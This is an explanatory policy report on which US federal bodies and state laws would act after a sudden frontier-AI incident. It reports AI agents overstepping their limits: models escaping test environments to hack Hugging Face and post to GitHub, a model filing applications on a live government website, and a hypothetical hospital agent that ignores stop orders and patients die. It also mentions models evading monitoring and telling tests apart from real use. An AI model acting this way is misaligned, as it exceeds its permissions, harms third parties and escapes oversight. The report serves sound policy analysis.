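# Who would act first after a sudden AI incident in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom

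## What is a sudden AI incident, and what would a government need to be able to do?

A sudden AI incident is an event, unfolding over hours or days, in which a frontier model (one of the world's most capable AI models) causes serious harm, turns out to be capable of causing it, or has its underlying files stolen or leaked. A handful of companies make frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The company that trains a model, and usually also runs it, is called its developer (the EU's term is "provider"). Frontier models are general-purpose, so the same one can draft a contract, suggest a chemical synthesis and look for flaws in a bank's software. Unlike a plane crash, which falls to the aviation authorities, an AI incident may therefore not fall to any one regulator.

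*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments take a scenario, however unlikely, and ask what the state would need if it happened today. Suppose an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Who would detect that? Which agency would be responsible, and what legal power would let it stop the model? A government can check whether it has answers without settling how likely the scenario is. Governments have mostly prepared for such crises by trying to predict them, which Mengesha and colleagues consider unreliable. They note that influenza topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations failed to anticipate the symptomless spread that defined COVID-19.

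### Weights, and why only some models have an off switch

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which it uses to turn a question into an answer. Producing the weights of a leading model through training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying them costs almost nothing by comparison. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable hardware can run the model.

Most frontier developers keep their models' weights on servers they control. Customers send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface and get back only the output. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards for all users at once, or switch the model off and later back on. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic took down its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026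 to comply with a US directive. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026) reported that access began returning on 1 July.

Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They cannot switch these models off once people have downloaded them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, explains that websites can delete the copies they host, which deters casual users. But a determined person can find a copy elsewhere or may already have saved one. That person can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards and ignore any fix the developer issues later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that once weights are out, the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse the release.

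Switching off a hosted model stops further use, but does nothing about passwords or files that an attacker has already taken. It may not delay further incidents for long either. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so if a closed model shows an alarming ability today, a model that nobody can recall may well have it before long. A government would then have to act outside the model, chiefly through the companies that rent out the computers it would need.

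### Three kinds of incident

The plainest kind of sudden AI incident is one in which harm is already under way. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, in an environment with restricted internet access. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) recounts how the models escaped and, in pursuit of the test's goal, broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and for some days neither company knew how the test and the damage were connected.

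A dangerous capability finding is evidence, from testing or use, that a model could enable serious harm, obtained before any harm has occurred. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers' tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons, and that the developers released the models with additional safeguards. Because the tests had not shown that a novice could build a weapon with a model's help, the next step was a judgement call, and the developers made it. Testers may also miss a dangerous capability, since models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. With no victim to raise the alarm, outsiders may never hear of a finding unless the developer chooses to disclose it or a rule requires it to.

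The remaining kind of incident is the theft or leak of weights that the developer meant to keep private. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. The nearest example they give, an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems, is less serious. An intruder who obtained a frontier model's weights could strip out its safeguards and would have none of a legitimate company's reasons (reputation, liability, customers) to be careful with it. Research that Bengio and colleagues cite suggests that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers, and some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years. A theft may have no visible effect at first. The damage comes later, perhaps in another country, and the developer cannot switch off the stolen copy.

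One event can be of more than one kind. The Hugging Face break-in was both harm under way and a finding of dangerous capability in the models that carried it out.

### The developer as first mover

A developer that hosts its own model has the records of what the model did and the means to halt it, neither of which governments routinely have. A day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, it described a separate case in which an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused that model itself. Developers usually stop their own models, and it is hard to see how any agency could act as quickly. An official who learns of a problem by phone still has to establish which model is involved, find a legal basis for acting and reach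 someone at the company, which then stops the model.

The developer does not always see the problem first, though. The dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) are instructive:

- **11 July:** OpenAI's models first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.
- **19 July:** An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs.
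- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its own problem with the attack on Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public.

*AISN #78*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), also describes the public part of this sequence, from Hugging Face's announcement to OpenAI's admission days later. Hugging Face had suspected a frontier developer because the attack was sophisticated, but it did not know which one. It had the early evidence, but OpenAI controlled the runs and made its first move to stop them eight days after the first commands on Hugging Face's servers.

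Some of a developer's staff can also know about a problem that its leaders do not understand. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed disallowed internet access by an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself), but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp its significance.

Still, nobody outside the company could have halted those models within minutes, and the same is true of any model that runs only on its developer's servers. In practice, then, the question is which public body acts first after the developer. If a model's weights are stolen, the developer may be the first to notice and can warn people, but it cannot recall the copy.

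### Four kinds of power

A public body that wants to do something about an incident may need any of four powers.

A body has the power to be told when a law or an agreement obliges the developer or the victim to report to it without being asked. The other powers usually depend on this one, since an agency cannot investigate an event it has not heard of. The trigger for reporting also matters, because a duty to report harm does not cover a worrying test result.

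A body with the power to demand information or access can compel answers and documents, or examine the model itself. After the Hugging Face attack, executives at other AI companies had no such power and called publicly for more detail. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete, without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions at a round table. The full report appeared on 26 August, 36 days after the disclosure. That may be reasonable for a careful inquiry, but it would be a very long wait for an agency trying to work out whether other companies' systems were still exposed.

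The power to order a stop covers instructions to suspend a model, restrict who may use it or withdraw it from the market. It is most effective against a hosted model and least effective against weights already in circulation.

The power to coordinate and help victims seems the least coercive. It includes warning others who may be at risk, bringing the right agencies together, and sending technical staff to an organisation under attack. Much of this needs no authority over the developer.

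Mengesha and colleagues rated possible government actions against a range of crisis scenarios. Mobilising institutions came at or near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. But when they counted only the actions that would decide how a crisis ended, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a model's deployment in 32%, the highest share of any action. These results suggest that coordination is nearly always useful but seldom enough on its own, while an order to stop is needed less often but can decide the outcome. The figures are uncertain because the team did the rating itself and had covered only 13 of 65 actions, and it treats the ranking as tentative. The raters also judged that, in the vast majority of cases, a government could not use the action in time unless it had prepared beforehand. This result seems more reliable because it depends less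 on exact scores.

A body may hold one of these powers without the others, because legislatures and ministers created the bodies at different times for different jobs. An office that tests models may understand a dangerous capability better than anyone else in government but have no power to keep the model off the market. Export control officials can forbid a transfer abroad, but it is not their job to help a hospital whose computers have stopped working. A cybersecurity agency can help that hospital but may have no authority over the model's developer. Each body then depends on another for what it lacks, and the response can stall while one waits for the other.

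### Statutory powers and voluntary agreements

Each of the four powers can be statutory, meaning that legislation grants it, or rest on a voluntary agreement. A company must comply with a statutory power, and usually faces a fine or a court order if it doesn't. Under a voluntary agreement, the company does the same things by choice and may stop. Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary at the start of 2026, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into legal requirements.

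The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU AI Act began on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on Bengio and colleagues' survey. News followed within days that the White House had completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. The US framework, by contrast, was voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check what the companies had agreed to do or hold them to it.

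Voluntary arrangements can be useful. OpenAI delayed the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request, Fatimah reports, and a request can work faster than a legal order. Companies also have reasons to agree, including the hope of avoiding stricter measures. But voluntary arrangements may fail when a company never signed one, disagrees with the government about the danger, or has a rival about to release a similar model. Mengesha and colleagues argue that commercial pressure tends to prevail in that last case. A presidential executive order does not solve this problem, because it directs federal agencies and binds a private company only where a statute or the Constitution already gives the president that authority.

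A government also needs staff to use its legal authority. The US office that tests frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Associated Press now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it in November as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer with an urgent test result could reasonably be unsure whom to contact.

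In December 2026 the main bodies and their powers were as follows.

| Jurisdiction | Body | Kinds of power | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | CAISI, which tests frontier models | Be told; access for testing | Voluntary |
| United States | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Be told of cyberattacks; coordinate and help victims | Mostly voluntary for companies |
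| United States | National Security Agency (NSA) | Coordinate, for classified networks | Voluntary for developers |
| United States | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls | Demand information; order a stop to exports | Statutory |
| United States | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | Demand information; seek a stop through legal proceedings | Statutory |
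| European Union | AI Office of the European Commission | Be told; demand information or access; order a stop | Statutory |
| European Union | National cyber response teams, with the EU agency ENISA | Be told of cyberattacks; coordinate and help victims | Statutory for listed sectors |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models | Be told; access for testing | Voluntary |
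| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre | Coordinate and help victims | Voluntary |
| United Kingdom | Regulators of single fields, such as data protection | Demand information; order a stop, within their field | Statutory |

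## Is any US agency in charge?

No US agency is in charge of sudden AI incidents. CAISI, the office that knows most about frontier models, can test only what developers agree to show it. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump announced in October 2026, has the job of coordinating everyone else, but no statute gives it power over a company. The agencies that have that kind of power, including BIS and the FTC, received it for other purposes.

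### CAISI and its agreements

CAISI started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) confirms that the office is still at NIST and is now called CAISSI, though its agreements and the bills about it use the earlier name, CAISI.

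Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in the summer, puts the total closer to $15 million because it includes half of a two-year government loan. By that estimate, the UK's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Even so, Transformer reports that CAISI is widely believed to have some of the best technical people in Washington. Its head of AI safety at the time was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend).

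The institute gets access to frontier models through agreements with their developers. It signed its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's instructions.

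Under the agreements, CAISI can evaluate a model before and after its public release and do research with the developer. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model itself can do. Someone who stole the model and removed its safeguards would have roughly the same capabilities. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased.

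NIST also calls CAISI the industry's primary point of contact in government for testing, joint research and best practice. Its announcement does not mention any duty to report incidents or any right to delay a release. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to CAISI.

CAISI therefore cannot force a developer to hand over a model, share its records after an incident, delay a launch or withdraw a released model. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, CAISI could have asked OpenAI for its logs, but OpenAI could have refused. CAISI could then only have tried to persuade an agency with statutory powers to act.

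CAISI can offer expertise in an emergency. For example, it worked with the company Scale AI to develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. FedScoop reports that the roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested were right about half the time, and the best about two-thirds. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered. Results like these could help officials judge whether an alarming demonstration is new or typical of current models. The policy decision belongs to the government, as Scale's head of policy said, but CAISI is not the part of government that makes it.

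### The TRAINS taskforce

CAISI also chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of experts from other agencies. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members in November 2024 were the Defense Department, with the NSA; Homeland Security, with CISA; the National Institutes of Health; and the Energy Department, with ten of its national laboratories.

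More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. They develop ways to test models, jointly assess national security risks and run red-teaming exercises, in which experts try to make a model do harm. The subjects range from nuclear and biological weapons to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

TRAINS gives CAISI access to expertise it lacks on its own. Someone who can tell whether a model's advice on nuclear material is dangerous probably works at an Energy Department laboratory and has the security clearance to discuss it. If a developer reported that a model was giving such advice, TRAINS would be a sensible place to find the right person. But its published tasks are research and testing, not receiving incident reports or running a response, and its members would still need their own agencies' authority to act on what they found.

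### CAISI's bad year

Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became head of CAISI in April 2026. The White House removed him after four days, which Transformer says was attributed partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him, and PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported Fall's departure in July. In November the head of NIST was still also serving as CAISI's acting director, according to ABC News.

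The office also became less visible. In May the Commerce Department gave no explanation when it removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why. CAISI could presumably still warn other agencies privately, but a hospital or a state government trying to judge a newly reported danger had lost a public source of information that did not rely on the developer's claims.

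According to Transformer, CAISI was only peripherally involved in the summer's two big decisions about frontier models, the June order that led Anthropic to take Fable and Mythos offline and the delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department formally made the decision on Anthropic's models, but Transformer reports that it resulted from a struggle among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

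CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline. Fall received a briefing on what the model could do and held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials. Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little effect on the outcome. That conclusion is less certain than CAISI's lack of a formal role in the decision, because outsiders can't easily check who persuaded whom in the White House.

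Transformer also points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with these models list several vulnerabilities that the UK's AISI found and none that CAISI found. I would be inclined to read little into this difference by itself, since CAISI may share its results privately, especially when the testing is classified.

CAISI's officials report informally to a White House office, which might give CAISI more influence. Some people who spoke to the Associated Press thought the arrangement could bring it prominence and perhaps money. Critics feared that the White House would soften or suppress findings that the industry disliked. Both could be right. In an emergency, reporting directly to the White House would save time, but officials elsewhere would have more reason to wonder whether they were hearing the testers' own judgement.

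### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among them. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which probably explains CAISI's new name.

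The accord came after several developers disclosed that models had reached outside systems during tests. It calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
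3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

These sensible measures might well have helped at OpenAI, where one team noticed disallowed internet access weeks before the company's leaders understood its significance. But in Mascellino's account, the reports go no further than the company's board. None of the four layers requires the company to notify a public body of an incident.

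The third layer also leaves open how independent an auditor can be if the company picks it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) had just criticised how safety claims rely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they select. It proposed a separate clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

The accord creates no regulatory requirements and sets no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding", but by early November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were complying. The text says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. The accord's supporters immediately disagreed about how much it had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord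 only "a start", whereas Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Before October, the government had no obvious place to coordinate its response to an AI incident. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were attacking the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Trump responded with the Super Intelligence Force five days after the accord.

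Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Its other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who became the government's personnel chief in 2025. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members.

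Trump announced the Force in a social media post. Its task is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers and religious organisations among those it will approach. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the Force would have.

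The Force appears to rest on the president's general authority to organise the executive branch, which lets it bring officials together but not compel a company to answer them. Of its four leaders, only Ferguson heads an agency that regularly investigates companies and takes them to court.

CISA, which helps organisations under cyberattack, has no seat on the Force. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted its absence the day after the announcement. CISA still has a role in AI security, since it belongs to TRAINS and helped write guidance on AI incidents later that month. But if a developer warned the Force that its model was attacking power companies, someone would have to remember to bring in CISA, which already works with those companies.

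The Force had its first case within days. Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website in May and August, after the practice version of the form failed to load. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic reported this to the government itself, and the department processed none of the applications. The Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) calls this a mandate, though the Force cited no penalty and has no statutory power of its own to impose one.

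The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that this began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

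Michael was assigned to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took on a working group about the accord. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but that no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting. A day later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices, also voluntary, for preparing for and responding to incidents during training.

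The White House has told companies that they must report, but the official who will decide how is still designing the process. In early November the White House was still citing the Force's creation and the commissioned report as progress, and no public account up to then describes a working reporting system.

The Force might get some leverage from the export controls Michael has threatened. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that he promised to use a range of executive tools against companies that refuse to work with the government. After June, developers have reason to take that seriously. However, Michael does not run BIS, so he would have to get the Commerce Department to act, and export controls are a severe response to, say, a late incident report.

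### Bills to put CAISI into law

A commerce secretary set up CAISI, and another could rename it again or close it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would establish the office in law. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

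Obernolte thought $20 million was too little for the work the bill assigns. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed removing a cap on how many technical experts the office could hire, but withdrew that too. Transformer attributes the funding limit to a House rule that holds such bills to a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

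After the committee vote, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. If it does not pass both before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next.

Passing the bill would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not put it in charge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the money would let the office do roughly what it does now, a little better. The bill leaves the question of further powers to a study, which would also cover moving CAISI out of NIST. Some legislators have discussed putting it in the Department of Energy, War or State, since the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth, which safety warnings may hinder.

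A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act by Obernolte and his Democratic colleague Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million a year and have CAISI license the private organisations that audit frontier developers. Each developer would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. As of the summer, the sponsors had not introduced the draft as a bill, and it had lost the support of most Democrats because it would override many state AI laws.

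### Should CAISI be able to give orders?

The argument for keeping CAISI a voluntary, technical office is that developers might otherwise share less with it. They already lend it unreleased models with the safeguards removed, which lets the government see the models' most alarming behavior. If CAISI could also block a launch, a company's lawyers would want to control every file the company shared. The 40-odd evaluations are consistent with this argument but don't prove it, because developers may have other reasons to cooperate, such as winning government contracts.

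Voluntary work can also be quick. NIST says it drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with changes in AI, and a developer and a tester who already know each other can start on a problem the same afternoon. The example of the UK's AISI suggests that an office can be useful without the power to give orders, since AISI's results reach developers and other parts of government. But AISI's influence may depend on its funding and connections. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and CAISI has had no comparable standing in Washington.

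I find the argument that voluntary agreements encourage candour much more persuasive for testing before a release than for a live incident. Before release, a developer wants to learn about flaws while it can still fix them cheaply. A voluntary agreement is weakest once a model has harmed somebody, because the developer's records of those flaws may become evidence in a lawsuit, which gives it a reason to hold them back just when officials need them.

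People who want binding powers can point to how the government regulates car safety. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News compares CAISI with the federal road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. CAISI still does testing, but it no longer publishes its assessments, and it has never been able to make a standard compulsory. But the events of June are a reason to be wary of giving binding powers to officials who pay little attention to the testers, because a government can take a model offline quickly and still be wrong about how dangerous it is.

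The two jobs need not go to the same office. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, while the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. A similar arrangement would keep CAISI's role technical and give another body the power to order a stop. But the safety board can subpoena evidence, so it does not depend on an airline's goodwill. CAISI would need at least that power to investigate an uncooperative developer.

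## Must a developer report an incident to any US authority?

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires a frontier developer to report an incident simply because it involves AI, even if a model has escaped the developer's controls or helped someone commit a crime. A company may have to report an incident for another reason. Makers of automated vehicles must report certain crashes, for example, and a 2022 law called CIRCIA deals with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

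The executive order of 2 June did not require developers to report incidents. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, describes the order's framework for national security assessments as voluntary and notes that the order ruled out compulsory licensing before release. The Super Intelligence Force's later demand for immediate disclosure did not create a legal duty either.

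California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that deal with incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only California's law is therefore in force for the rest of 2026.

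### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires frontier developers to report incidents. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", defined as one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

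This threshold is simple but may not measure danger very well. As training becomes more efficient, a company can build a highly capable model with less computing power, and SB 53 encourages but does not require it to report incidents involving a model below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition.

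A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

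A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

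These definitions leave out much of what a government would want to know early. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California until somebody was hurt. It also would not have to report a test showing that its model could help a novice make a pathogen. This is odd, because the legislature described incident reporting in its findings as a way for the government to respond when threatening capabilities emerge.

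The Hugging Face break-in in July was at best a borderline case for reporting under SB 53, which was already in force. No injuries were reported, so the loss of control alone would not have required a report. OpenAI would have had to report only if its models had deceived it to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about both conditions. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly two days after its internal alert, much sooner than SB 53 would have required a report.

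The developer ordinarily has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the purpose of reporting is to track severe events and address them in a timely manner. Fifteen days may be soon enough for tracking but is far too long for an emergency response.

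If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority need not be Cal OES, the office that receives California's incident reports, so Cal OES could hear about the most urgent incidents two weeks after the police.

Cal OES must review the incident reports developers send. It or the state attorney general may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 does not let Cal OES demand a developer's logs, examine the model or order the developer to stop it.

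Large developers also send Cal OES a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring developers to tell officials, before releasing a model, that they have found a dangerous capability, but a quarterly summary might arrive long after the finding. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments.

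The maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it, and only against a large frontier developer. Smaller developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under SB 53. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue, so the publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry it more.

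SB 53's whistleblower protections could reveal information that a company would rather withhold. They cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for reporting to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can therefore raise an alarm before anyone is hurt, when the company itself may have nothing to report.

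Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. A channel like this might have helped the OpenAI team that noticed disallowed internet access in May, but only if someone on the team had recognised the danger.

Outsiders cannot easily find out how many incidents developers have reported to California. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the reporting portal and lists no incidents, but developers may still have reported some. Cal OES must produce anonymised, aggregated annual summaries beginning on 1 January 2027.

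### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. She thought the bill imposed broad obligations without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they brought the act much closer to SB 53. The two laws now define a frontier developer and a critical safety incident in almost identical words, so New York's law has the same gaps.

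New York's deadline is much shorter. *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report after determining that an incident has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company can't delay the deadline by leaving its investigation open, as it might try to do in California, where the 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

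Reports will go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that is only just getting started. In September, Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported the hire. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives 10 November as the opening date of DIGIT's portal. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

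Large developers must register with DIGIT, which could be as useful in an emergency as the incident reports. The amending bill published by the New York State Senate requires each developer to name a main contact and two backups for government inquiries, so an official with an urgent question outside office hours would at least know whom to call.

DIGIT may also write rules requiring further information after an incident. Spangler reports that Hochul has raised the possibility of requiring a "kill switch", but the RAISE Act gives DIGIT no express power to order a model offline.

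| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Cal OES | DIGIT |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Maximum fine, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
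| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No |
| First anonymised summary due | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

### An example: deaths in Ohio

Suppose a hospital in Ohio uses a frontier model as an agent to manage some of its equipment. The agent ignores instructions to stop and shuts down several machines, and three patients die. The model's developer, a large company in California, finds out at 7 p.m. on Friday 4 December 2026.

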